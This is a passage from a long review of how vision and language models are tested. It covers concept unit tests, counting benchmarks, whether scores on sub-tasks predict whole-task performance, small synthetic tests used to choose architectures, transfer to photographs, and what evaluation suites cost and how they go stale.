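The two copies can be compared without settling any of this. They had the same design and almost the same score on the ordinary test, but separating the groups lowered one copy's score at 7:8 by 13 points and the other's by 7. With 1,024 examples per condition, the choice of test pictures is unlikely to explain such large drops. The first copy also did 10 points worse on opposite sides than on mixed pairs, while the second did about equally well on both. Two models can evidently score almost the same on a test while processing the pictures differently.

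### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tried to test what happens inside a model directly. They started from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what concepts have to be like:

- Concepts cause thoughts and behaviour.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They combine into larger concepts and thoughts, which get their meaning from the parts.
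- People learn many of them.
- Different people can share the same concept.

Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, since few people doubt that networks learn. They turned the rest into four tests and ran them on five image models. The pictures belonged to 18 classes with invented names, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges.

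The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the class from a model's activations, and probes to detect each property separately. They also used a method for removing a property from the activations.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The class name changes when the relevant property of the picture changes | About 98% correct |
| Same type | A probe for "horizontal" also works on classes it wasn't trained on | About 75% correct after training on one class per property, higher with more classes |
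| Modularity | After the removal of one property, probes no longer detect it but still detect the others | Largely passed |
| Causation | After the removal of one property, the classifier can no longer use it to name the class | All five models failed |

For the grounding test, Lovering and Pavlick used minimal pairs that kept the positions and sizes of the shapes the same. They also checked for a colour shortcut by training on data where 99% of each class had its own colour. On new pairs without this link between colour and class, the models pretrained on other images still got about 75% right, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

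People did worse than the models on the original task. When 150 people saw three examples of each class and then classified new pictures, the majority choice was correct only 63% of the time. They often confused clean and fuzzy edges, but the edges were hard to see, so these errors don't show that people lacked the concept of a fuzzy edge.

The causation result was harder to interpret. When the researchers removed layout from the activations, the probe could no longer detect it, but the classifier still distinguished the layouts far better than chance. The classifier must have used a different part of the activations than the probe did. Perhaps the models store "horizontal ovals with clean edges" both as a single concept and as separate parts, and the classifier uses only the single concept.

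The removal method could also be at fault. It deleted only the most obvious trace of a property, and further rounds of deletion damaged the other properties. Lovering and Pavlick treat the method as part of the system they are testing, so a failure doesn't show whether the problem lies in the model or the method.

They looked for an answer in the models' earlier layers. The separate properties appeared before the whole classes, as expected if the models built the classes from those properties. The overall error rates for properties and classes also roughly matched. But until the final layer, the two kinds of mistakes mostly occurred on different pictures, so the question of causation stayed open.

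The experiments by Ma and colleagues provide better evidence of causation, because copying an internal state changed the model's answer. But that state contained everything the model had stored at that point, so copying it doesn't isolate the concept "left" either.

### Does a pass show that a model understands counting?

A pass on one counting test is evidence only that the model usually gives the right number for that range of numbers, kind of picture and form of answer. The range alone makes a large difference. In tests by Jia and colleagues, nine models counted dots with at least 80% accuracy up to a limit that ranged from 3 dots for Grok 4.20 to 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so all nine would have passed a test with no more than three dots.

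If a model understands counting, its answers should follow the rules of counting, and testers can check this without knowing what happens inside the model. One rule is that counting order doesn't change the total, so Jia and colleagues told models to tag the same dots in opposite orders. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same total on 44% of the pictures, compared with 65% when it repeated the same order. For Gemini 3.7 Flash the figures were 86% and 87%, so reversing the order made almost no difference.

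The researchers also secretly removed a correct tag while a model was counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced the missing tag in 84% of cases, which suggests that it was using the tags to keep track. Together with its accuracy, these checks are reasonable evidence that it understands counting, at least for dots. The evidence for Flash-Lite is much weaker, although it also counts small numbers of dots correctly.

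Even Gemini 3.7 Flash doesn't always count. Jia and colleagues read 30 of its written answers about pictures with 80 or more dots. In six, it added up the dots row by row and got the right total every time. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated each one and added the estimates. Eight of these totals were exactly right, so if the written reasoning is accurate, more than half of the 14 correct answers came from estimates. A correct total therefore doesn't prove that the model counted the dots. Estimating isn't evidence that it doesn't understand counting, though, since people also estimate large numbers.

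A model that follows the rules of counting should also cope with unfamiliar pictures, which is one practical reason to care about understanding. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted the objects correctly in only 52% of photographs with 8 to 80 objects, well within the range it could handle with dots. It may have had trouble with recognising or separating the objects rather than with counting them, and a test with dots can't show which.

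## Do results on the parts predict performance on the whole?

Testing a model's abilities separately can give the wrong idea of whether it can do a task that combines them. For example, a shop that wants to count stacked boxes by camera might test a model on counting the boxes in view, working out how many are hidden, and adding. The model might pass all three tests but fail to combine those abilities to count the whole stack. It might also lack one of the abilities but reach the right count another way.

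Good scores on the parts leave some doubt about the whole even when combining them takes no skill. Suppose a task has two steps, and a model gets the first right with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$. Then

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both right}) \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, it gets both right between 80% and 90% of the time, depending on how often its errors fall on the same questions. With ten such steps and independent errors, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time.

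A score below the lower limit suggests that the model has trouble combining the steps. For example, Kuhnle's four designs were 97% accurate on single statements, which puts the lower limit for joined statements at 94%, but they scored only 73–74% on those.

### Integration tests

Programmers have the same problem, so they also write integration tests, which run several parts of a program together. For example, one part might write 3 April as "3/4", while another reads that as 4 March. Both parts pass their unit tests because each does what its programmer intended. The fault appears only when a test sends a date from one part to the other.

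A failed unit test is more informative in software than in a neural network, because a programmer can read the code to see whether the program uses the faulty part. A tester who divides block counting into columns, layers and hidden blocks is guessing that the model counts that way. To check the guess, the tester has to ask the model about both the parts and the whole on the same pictures.

### Counting stacked blocks

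Researchers at NVIDIA and Yale did this in *Spatial-IQ*, which they released in July 2026. They took the main task from an intelligence test for children. The model is shown a computer-generated stack of identical objects, such as cubes or soup cans, and has to give the total number, including hidden objects that must be there to hold up the others.

The nine sub-tasks are to name the objects, to find those in the top layer, and to count:

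- separate clusters
- columns
- layers
- visible objects
- visible objects directly under the top ones
- all visible objects that support the top ones
- visible objects that rest directly on a hidden one.

The researchers used 3,000 test pictures and asked each question separately, so a model couldn't build on its earlier answers. People got 82.1% of the totals right. The best of the eight models without special training, Qwen3.5-27B, got 17.7%. The leading models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do much better. The more lasting result is how each model's answers to the different questions related to one another.

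| | Total right | Total right when both component counts are right | Errors add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.1% | 90.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7% | 88.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% | 48.0% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 66.9% | 43.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 8.3% | 56.2% | 32.8% |

The middle column covers only the pictures where the person or model correctly counted both the visible objects and the objects resting on hidden ones. Gemini still got the total wrong in more than half of these pictures. Qwen was only three points more accurate than Gemini overall, but 41 points better at turning correct counts into a correct total.

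The last column shows how often the error in the total equals the sum of the errors in the two counts. Suppose a stack has ten visible objects, two of which rest on two hidden ones. If a model reports nine visible objects, two resting on hidden ones and a total of 11, its second count is correct and it is one short in both the visible count and the total, so its errors add up. The researchers compared errors because the counts don't always add up to the total. When hidden objects are stacked on each other, as in 17.9% of the pictures, there are more hidden objects than visible ones resting on them.

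Gemini's 48.0% is good evidence that right answers on the parts don't guarantee a right answer on the whole, but weaker evidence that Gemini can't combine counts. A model that counts afresh for each question might count nine blocks the first time and ten the next. The researchers asked each question only once per picture, so their results can't distinguish this inconsistency from a failure to combine counts. Asking for the total twice would have helped to tell them apart.

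### Right totals with wrong parts

If failing a part means failing the whole, then whenever the whole is right, its parts should be right too. The researchers measured this with

$$I = P(\text{part right} \mid \text{whole right}).$$

One study treated counting columns and layers as steps towards counting the visible objects. When people counted the visible objects correctly, their answers about columns and layers were right 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 78.2% for Qwen and 56.7% for Gemini.

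People got about 59% of the final totals right in pictures where they had miscounted the visible objects. The published figures imply that more than half of Gemini's correct totals came from pictures where at least one of its two component counts was wrong. It may have guessed, made errors that cancelled out, or used a different method.

A wrong answer to a sub-task can also come from a confusing question. People scored only 63.4% on counting columns, well below their score on the total, which supposedly depends on the column count. When they could choose between pictures with the columns marked, they scored 93.6%. Most of them evidently could find the columns, so the low score was due more to the question than to their ability.

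Results on the parts partly predict performance on the whole. Some of the link comes from easy pictures, where people and models tend to get everything right. After the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each picture and the overall strength of each model, a right answer on a supposed earlier step was still associated with a 20-point higher chance of counting the visible objects correctly, and a 16-point higher chance of correctly answering the question about objects resting on hidden ones.

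### Supplying the parts and training on them

When the researchers gave three models the correct intermediate values, accuracy on the total rose from 14–18% to 77–81%. The total is by definition the number of visible objects plus the number of hidden ones, so this mainly shows that the models can complete the calculation when the harder steps are done for them. It doesn't show that they use these steps when they work alone.

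About a fifth of the totals were still wrong. If the values supplied were the answers to the sub-tasks, their sum would be too low whenever hidden objects are stacked on each other, which would account for most of the remaining errors.

The researchers also trained two sizes of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, in three ways. They trained one version on only the totals and another to write out the sub-task answers before the total. They made the third by training the second further, with rewards for totals that were right or close.

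| Training | Total, 7B model | Total, 32B model | Hidden-object question, 7B | Hidden-object question, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 2.9% | 45.3% | 50.4% |
| Totals only | 39.7% | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sub-tasks and totals | 40.8% | 46.7% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Sub-tasks and totals, then rewards | 50.7% | 62.6% | 76.0% | 78.2% |

The models that learned only totals improved greatly on the whole task but never answered the hidden-object question correctly. Their zeros don't show that they couldn't find hidden objects, because they had learned to answer with the total and did so for 88–93% of the sub-task questions. The scores in the last two rows aren't directly comparable with scores from separate questions, because they come from a single written answer that included every step.

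In another experiment, the researchers trained the smaller model on the sub-tasks but blanked out the totals. The sum of the last two numbers it wrote was the right total for 25.6% of a separate set of pictures, compared with 29.2% for the version that had also learned the totals. Training on the parts therefore gave most of the improvement on the full task. This result is less surprising because nearly half of the training pictures had no hidden objects, so the visible count was already the total.

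### The form of the answer

The link between parts and whole also depended on how the models had to answer. When they chose the total from five options, every model scored within a percentage point of the 20% expected from guessing, while people scored 86.2%. Claude chose the right visible count 52.6% of the time, but it did no better on the total when both of its component answers were right (18% correct) than when both were wrong (21%). With three options, its accuracy on the total when both were right rose to 51%.

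Some models answered by editing the picture, for example by colouring the visible objects. Qwen-Image-Edit coloured the visible objects correctly in only 3.3% of pictures but wrote the right total in 12.0%. A tester who used only one of these forms of answer could reach a very different conclusion about whether the total depends on the parts.

The researchers describe their sub-tasks as a diagnostic tool and a training signal, not as "a proven causal prerequisite" for counting the stack.

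### Stating a fact without using it

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, ran a cleaner test of whether a model can combine two abilities. In this study from October 2026, a model had to count objects in a scene and then work out the number after two changes described in words. Zhang and Lu asked three separate questions about each of 160 sequences:

- What is the initial count?
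- What is the count after both changes?
- What is the count after both changes, given the correct initial count?

They tested three sizes of Qwen3.5.

| Size | Initial count right | Of these, final count wrong | Of these failures, repaired by supplying the initial count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 104 of 160 | 64 of 104 | 35 of 64 |
| 9B | 100 of 160 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 27B | 96 of 160 | 11 of 96 | 11 of 11 |

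Applying the changes wasn't too hard for the two larger models, which got every answer right when they received the initial count and the changes as symbols. The 9B model could therefore do both parts of the task in 100 of the sequences, but it failed the whole task in half of them. This is much clearer evidence than Gemini's block counts, because giving the model the symbols corrected every failure.

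Failure on the part also predicted failure on the whole much better here. The results imply that the smallest model got the final count right in only 4 of the 56 cases where it got the initial count wrong, the middle one in 6 of 60 and the largest in 9 of 64. A model that doesn't know how many chairs there were can hardly work out how many are left, whereas there are more ways to reach the total when counting a stack of blocks.

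Zhang and Lu also asked models how the relation between two objects, such as "behind", changes when the point of reference changes. The largest model stated the initial relation correctly in 41 of 47 scenes but gave the right final relation in only 4. When the prompt supplied the initial relation, the model got the final one right in all 47. When the prompt contained the same word but labelled it irrelevant, the model got 14 right. It needed to be told to start from that relation, not just shown the word. The smallest model did no better when given the correct initial relation.

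These models are small by current standards, and Zhang and Lu turned off step-by-step thinking in their main evaluation. The gap may be smaller for models that reason in writing, because writing down the initial count first supplies the missing step.

### Predicting which design will work at full size

Researchers who design language models train tiny models of several designs on artificial tasks, then use the results to choose a design for a large model. These tests can be useful even if they don't predict how accurate the large model will be, as long as they rank the designs correctly.

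*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes its artificial tasks as unit tests. In the recall task, a model reads a list of pairs, such as 4–7, 3–8 and 2–6, and has to answer 8 when it sees 3 again. Other tasks add irrelevant symbols, or require the model to copy a sequence, compress it into a single token or memorise fixed pairs. Training a model on each task takes only minutes.

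To check the predictions, Poli and colleagues trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when the model is better at predicting text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token of a text with $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right).$$

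A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

Designs with higher average scores on the small tests tended to have lower perplexity at the larger scale, especially within the same family of designs. The tests also helped the team find new designs that mix several kinds of layer and had up to 20% lower perplexity than the best existing designs for the same amount of computing. These results are good evidence that artificial tests can guide design, but weaker evidence for reporting each test separately, because the correlation is between the average score on the small tests and perplexity, which is also an average.

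Other researchers have adopted the approach. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) uses the same tests to compare new designs and assumes that the results predict performance at scale. *CogScale* (2026) offers 14 artificial tasks as a check before expensive training. It argues that scaling up a design is futile if it can't do basic tasks or doesn't come close to a standard Transformer, the design behind most language models.

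Rejecting every design that fails a basic task would be a mistake, because it would rule out the Transformer. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) gave 16 such tests to small models of 24 designs. One test requires a running total that keeps only the last digit, so the inputs 2, 7, 5 and 9 should give 2, 9, 4 and 3. Transformers did well at recall and copying but scored close to zero on tests that required tracking a changing state. Older recurrent networks were much better at those tests but struggled with recall. Comparing a new design with a Transformer, as *CogScale* also suggests, is safer than rejecting it for a failed test.

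The scoring makes some of these failures look worse than they are. On most of the tests, Zuhri and colleagues counted a sequence as correct only if every answer in it was right. If a model got each of 128 running totals right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get only about 28% of the sequences completely right.

### A larger test of the predictions

The most thorough follow-up concerns Canon layers, small components that let a language model combine each token directly with the three before it. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared designs on artificial tasks and found scores as far apart as 90% and 5%. These results suggested that Canon layers would improve Transformers and would bring gated linear attention, a simple design with a fixed-size memory, up to the level of the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet.

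Most of these differences disappeared when researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. In a sequel, also titled *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) repeated the comparison with 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters and at least ten times as much text. This time, the Transformers with Canon layers averaged 0.8 to 1.5 points higher across 13 standard benchmarks. In every setting, the worst run with the layers beat the best run without them.

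The prediction about the two memory designs also held, though the evidence is weaker at the largest size. At 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet led by 1.1 points but trailed by 0.3 points once both designs had Canon layers. At 8 billion parameters, its lead only shrank from 0.4 to 0.2 points.

In this case, small artificial tests predicted differences that a much larger experiment with ordinary text had not shown. These predictions are more convincing than an explanation after the fact because the tests came first. But they cover a few related designs, and Allen-Zhu introduced some of the designs he tested.

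The same models show that a model can do well on the whole and still fail on a part. Many of the models with a fixed-size memory matched or beat Transformers on the standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then asked them for a birth year stated earlier in the text. With 500 tokens of unrelated text between the birth year and the question, they were right 72–98% of the time, compared with at least 99.5% for Transformers. With 2,000 tokens, the fixed-memory models were right at most 73% of the time.

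Another test required combining two facts. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. Without unrelated text, the models were almost perfect at finding a year that the text stated directly. When they had to combine two sentences, no model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The largest Transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when unrelated text was added.

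The small tests also predicted that some designs would be better than others at combining facts over several steps. That prediction remains unconfirmed at full size because nearly all of the large models scored close to chance. *Physics of Language Models* warns that a design that fails at one level of difficulty might still learn the skill with more training.

### From artificial images to photographs

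Kuhnle's case for plain shapes also depends on the prediction that a model that does well on drawings will do well on photographs. Most of the evidence comes from comparing how models rank on the two kinds of image.

*BYO-Eval* asked models to count one to eight chess pieces in artificial images and in photographs of matching arrangements. For most models, the results agreed closely. *RealityBench* (2026) made a broader comparison with 22 models and three tasks. The rank correlations between the two kinds of image were:

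- 0.79 for naming the visible side of a car
- 0.68 for reading a tape measure
- 0.63 for judging how badly a panel is damaged.

Correlations of this size are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but they leave room for many pairs of models to change places.

A model's score can change even if its rank doesn't. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models scored lower on realistic artificial street scenes than on real photographs but ranked in the same order. Scores can also be lower on photographs. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, scored lower when counting photographed objects than when counting dots.

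*KamonBench* (2026) gives the strongest evidence against transfer. Its four models learned to describe artificial images of Japanese family crests by their parts. On 111 real images whose parts had all appeared in training, no model described more than one crest completely correctly. They did much better on artificial versions of the same crests, so unfamiliar combinations of parts can't explain the failure. Converting the real images to grey or to black and white reduced some errors but didn't eliminate the failure.

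The block-counting models did better. *Spatial-IQ* used photographs of 50 real stacks of cardboard boxes to test the 7B models that had been trained only on artificial stacks.

| Training | Artificial stacks | Photographed stacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Totals only | 39.7% | 24.0% |
| Sub-tasks and totals | 40.8% | 28.0% |
| Sub-tasks and totals, then rewards | 50.7% | 38.0% |

The order is the same on the photographs, but the trained models scored 13 to 16 points lower. There were only 50 stacks, so the four-point difference between the two middle rows is two stacks. Qwen2.5-VL had already learned from a wide range of images before this training, which may be why it still worked on real boxes.

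Kuhnle trained his models from scratch on captioned shapes, so their results are a poor guide to performance on photographs, but they can still help a researcher compare designs. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) use simple artificial scenes to compare designs in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* because they can control exactly which combinations of objects a model sees during training. They treat a high score on new combinations as evidence that a design can recombine what it has learned about simple spatial relations, not that it can reason about complex scenes in general.

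## What a suite costs to build, run and maintain

A tester who wants separate results for each part of a task, for the whole task, and for both drawings and photographs needs far more questions than one who wants a single score. Short questions cost fairly little to run. It is harder to write tests that measure the right ability, and to replace them as models improve and developers train models to do well on them.

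### How many questions a suite needs

If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and it answers $n$ randomly chosen questions, its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. For a model that is 80% accurate, this gives the following margins:

| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
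| 10,000 | ±0.8 points |

A benchmark with 1,000 mixed questions can measure an overall score to within 2.5 points. A suite that measures each of 20 sub-skills as precisely needs 20,000 questions.

Small suites can't support detailed conclusions. In Blind-Spots-Bench, the best model scored 57% at counting objects in images, but that test had only 21 questions, so the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. Santelmo and colleagues asked each question four times, which averages out variation in a model's answers to the same question but not the effect of which 21 questions happened to be included.

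Comparing two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. If their errors are unrelated, the margin for the difference on 1,000 questions is 3.5 points. Models given the same test tend to fail many of the same questions, which narrows the margin. If two equally accurate models differ on only 10% of the questions, the margin is about 2 points.

### False differences

At the usual 5% level, a tester who compares two equally good models will find a significant difference one time in twenty. With twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false difference is

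$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

Ten models make 45 pairs, so a suite of twenty tests allows 900 comparisons. If the models were all equally good, about 45 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. Kuhnle raises the same problem about benchmarks, where some model versions look better by luck when many groups try many versions on one test set.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With twenty tests, each must meet a 0.25% level, which requires a difference of 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. If each test has 1,000 questions and the models' errors are unrelated, two models must differ by 5.4 points instead of 3.5. Lowering the threshold back to 3.5 points takes about 2,400 questions per test, or 48,000 for the suite.

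Repeating only the tests that show a difference, with new questions, often takes fewer questions in total than using a larger suite. A false difference has a 2.5% chance of reappearing in the same direction, so the chance that any of the twenty tests shows one in both rounds is also about 2.5%. Each repeat takes 1,000 questions, whereas the larger suite needs 28,000 more from the start. However, a small but real difference has to show up twice, so the tester is more likely to miss it. A simulator can supply the new questions on demand, but with a fixed dataset someone has to keep questions in reserve.

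### Building the tests

A simulator takes the most work at the start. Kuhnle developed ShapeWorld during a four-year doctorate and connected it to the English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules for English. Each piece of a caption, such as "red" or "to the left of", has an entry describing its meaning. The program joins the entries, and the grammar turns the result into a sentence.

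After that, adding new tests takes little work. A new shape needs one new entry, and a new kind of caption needs one new component. Kuhnle could also produce simple captions in Chinese with a list of Chinese entries and an existing Chinese grammar. The English grammar also works in reverse, so the program can read a caption that a model has written and check whether it is true of the picture.

The answer key is rarely wrong in such a test because the program has a record of what it drew. The captions can be strange, though. "More than no shape is a square" is grammatical, but hardly anyone would say it. This didn't matter for Kuhnle's models, which learned all their English from ShapeWorld, but a model trained on ordinary text might fail the question because of its wording. The program also leaves out debatable cases. For example, it calls one object bigger than another only if both have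 the same shape, so the test doesn't check how a model compares a large circle with a long rectangle.

Filtering existing datasets gives more realistic pictures, but the tester has to work out new rules for every ability. For counting, Mai and colleagues combined five datasets, including ones made for counting cars and people. They balanced the examples for each number and each kind of object, because if most pictures of apples showed seven, a model could do well on them by answering "seven" every time. For comparing distances, they made each kind of object the nearer one in half of its examples. For locating objects, they kept only images with a single object of the relevant kind and dropped very small ones.

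Any mistakes in the original labels carry over into the new test, and filtering can add more. For instance, Mai and colleagues tested action recognition using the middle frame of each video, which might not show the action clearly. Testers also can't include cases that nobody has photographed. Another problem is that public images may already be in a model's training data.

Templates need the least preparation. In the CheckList experiment, people using them wrote over 13 tests in two hours, with nearly 200 examples per test. Templates often produce repetitive wording and small grammatical mistakes, such as "a orange square".

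*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tests models that draw pictures from a description. The team made about 5,000 descriptions by filling templates from lists of objects, properties, numbers and spatial relations. One of the researchers reviewed them all and found almost none that needed removing. The team also wrote 250 harder descriptions by hand, with metaphors and crowded scenes.

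The six models ranked differently on the templates and the handwritten descriptions. Imagen 4.0 Ultra came first on the templates and third on the handwritten descriptions, while GPT Image 1 fell from third to fifth. The handwritten set has only 50 descriptions per ability, so some of these changes could be due to chance. But GPT Image 1's score for matching colours to objects dropped from 0.59 to 0.31, which is hard to explain by chance alone. A model that can draw "a pink stop sign and an orange bird" may still get the colours wrong when the sentence is more complicated.

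Marking the pictures was harder than writing the descriptions. Pramanik and colleagues used one program to find the objects and others to interpret the description and check the colours, shapes and textures. When they audited over 24,000 of the objects the first program had found, 96.6% were correct, though this figure doesn't count objects it missed. The final scores agreed only weakly with people's judgements. Four people rated 500 pictures, and the correlation between their average ratings and the automatic scores was 0.22, or 0.10 without rounding the averages. Two older automatic methods did worse, with correlations close to zero.

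Some of the marking errors follow from the design. The program judges position by the centres of objects in the flat picture, so it can't check "behind". For "4 green chairs and 2 red chairs", the counting score depends only on whether there are six chairs, so a picture with three of each colour would get full marks for counting. Questions with short, fixed answers avoid most of these problems, which is a good reason to use them whenever the ability being tested allows it.

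### Running the tests

In Kuhnle's experiments, most models took two to three hours on one graphics processor to train for 100,000 steps on a ShapeWorld test. The relation network took five to six hours because it compares every pair of image regions. On CLEVR, the same number of steps took most models 19 to 26 hours when they learned from raw images, and 32 to more than 50 hours when they used an image component already trained on photographs.

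These figures compare one small test with a whole benchmark. Training a model on all ten of Kuhnle's main ShapeWorld datasets at 100,000 steps each would take 20 to 30 hours, at least as long as 100,000 steps on CLEVR with raw images usually took. Kuhnle also ran each test three times, often for 200,000 steps. The advantage of small tests is that a researcher with a question about spatial relations can run only that test in an afternoon, look at the result and design the next one. Kuhnle sees this as a way for university groups without large computing budgets to contribute.

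Mai and colleagues had to adapt a language model separately for each combination of nine vision models and 14 abilities, a total of 126 training runs. They cut the computing time to an eighth by using a language model with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and the ranking of the vision models stayed similar. The smaller model is therefore a sensible choice for comparing vision models, but not for estimating how accurate a finished system with the larger model will be.

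Models that are already trained only have to answer the questions. Santelmo and colleagues published the cost of 100 questions for each model in their study, from which we can estimate the cost of a suite with 20,000 questions about images:

| Model | 100 questions | 20,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | $0.01 | $2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.23 | $46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.49 | $498 |
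| GPT-5.5 | $4.80 | $960 |

Plain counting questions might cost less, because Santelmo and colleagues chose questions that models found difficult and let the models reason at length. With the Bonferroni correction and 48,000 questions, testing GPT-5.5 would cost about $2,300. Drawing pictures is more expensive. Generating 20,000 pictures with Gemini 3 Pro Image, at $19.23 per 100, would cost about $3,800, excluding marking.

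Testing agents, which work through a task in many steps, costs far more per question. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a related benchmark with images costs over $2,200 for the most expensive model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports a cost of $285 to $30,581 for its full set of command-line tasks, depending on the model. *AutoformBench* (2026), which has models translate advanced mathematics into a language a computer can check, reports a cost of $125,606 for 3,069 attempts by nine models. Failed attempts made up 62% of that cost, including almost $30,000 spent on 59 tasks that no model solved.

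At the average of $48.40 per task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a suite of 20 agent abilities with 1,000 tasks each would cost $968,000 per model, which almost no one could afford. Testers can afford precise separate scores for abilities that a short question can test, such as counting, but not for abilities like keeping to a plan for an hour and a half.

Mixed benchmarks can be run with less computing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing for HELM, a large collection of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking. Another group cut the 14,000 questions of MMLU to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks, the best comparable reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

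These savings don't apply to ability profiles. A hundred well-chosen questions may be enough to estimate a total score, but divided among 20 sub-skills they leave five for each. Repeating tests to measure how reliable agents are raises the cost further. The article estimates that a $40,000 comparison of nine models on nine agent benchmarks would cost about $320,000 if run eight times.

### Tests that every model passes

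A benchmark stops helping people choose between models once every model passes it. Kuhnle observed that after the best models scored above about 95% on CLEVR, researchers competed for tiny gains, and the scores showed little about how the models differed.

A unit test that every model passes is still useful for checking the next model. Programmers keep running old tests because a later change can break something that used to work, and the same can happen with AI systems. When Santelmo and colleagues let models run Python code, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained nine points on the text questions, but GPT-5.4 lost five. Models often wrote correct code but made mistakes copying the text into it. There were only 108 text questions, so GPT-5.4's loss could be partly chance, but a tester would want to investigate it.

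Old tests can be short. If a model gets all $n$ questions right, its true error rate is probably below $3/n$, so 100 correct answers make an error rate above about 3% unlikely. A tester can keep a hundred questions from each old test and spend the rest of the budget on harder ones. With a simulator, making a test harder may only require changing a setting, such as the number of objects.

Other tests need more upkeep. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in its current index and 14 retired ones, several of which are earlier versions of current tests. For the October 2026 update of its factual knowledge test, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. The owner of a suite of twenty hand-made tests has to do this work for each one.

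### Leaks and training for the test

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which can include published test questions and their answers. Test makers can guard against this by keeping the questions or answers private, as Artificial Analysis now does for tests that make up 60% of its index. Outsiders then can't check the private material for mistakes.

A simulator also guards against memorised answers, because it can generate new questions for every round of testing. Kuhnle generated each dataset once and reused it, since generating the data took much longer than training a model. But most of that work went into the 500,000 training examples, and a new test set of 10,000 takes about a fiftieth as much work as the training set.

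New questions don't help if the model has learned to exploit patterns in the generator's output. Kuhnle's caption-only model, for example, learned to reject captions that named a held-out combination. Such captions made up 7.5% of the data for the test of simple statements, and the model got them all right. On the test of joined statements, they made up 14.5%, and it got 88% of them right. More captions from the same program would have contained the same cue. More recently, Brown and colleagues trained a video model on questions from VSI-Bench's templates, and most of its improvement remained when they took the videos away.

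Developers can also train a model on the tested ability without using any test questions. Kuhnle considers this harmless if the test is good, because the model does learn the ability. But the training may be narrower than the ability. A developer who knows that a suite tests counting with coloured dots can train a model on millions of generated pictures of dots, and the model may be no better at counting boxes in a warehouse. Its higher score would then reflect a real improvement in counting dots, but would not be a good guide to how well it counts anything else.

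To find out whether this has happened, a tester can publish the simulator but keep some of its settings secret, such as certain shapes, backgrounds or layouts. If a model does much better on the published settings than on the secret ones, its training was probably too narrow. This works only while the settings stay secret and for differences that the simulator can produce. Photographs are a better check on whether a model can count real objects.

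### Weaknesses nobody thought to test

A suite tests only for the weaknesses its writer has listed. Mai and colleagues chose their 14 abilities by reviewing earlier benchmarks and keeping only those that concern perception. This method is reasonable, but it tends to repeat what other researchers have already thought of. A tester would probably not think to check whether a model confuses left with behind only when "behind" is among the options.

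Santelmo and colleagues instead collected failures first and sorted them into sub-tasks afterwards. They asked each student for five questions and received about 287, then removed duplicates and questions that were too hard for people or too easy for models. The collection includes weaknesses that might not appear on a list of abilities, such as difficulty writing a string of an exact length or ignoring irrelevant information.

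The students were mostly trying to defeat two particular chatbots, so they may have missed weaknesses that only other models have. Because they kept looking until they found a failure, the questions don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

A program with a simulator could do some of the searching by trying many combinations of settings and reporting those on which a model does worst. ShapeWorld's number captions alone allow 56 combinations of shape and colour, six numbers and six modifiers, or 2,016 conditions. Testing each with 100 questions would take about 200,000 questions, which is affordable if the model is cheap to run.

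The program would also find many weaknesses that don't exist. A model with a true accuracy of 80% in every condition would score only about 65% in the worst of the 2,016 conditions by luck. The tester would therefore have to retest the worst conditions with new questions, as with differences between models.

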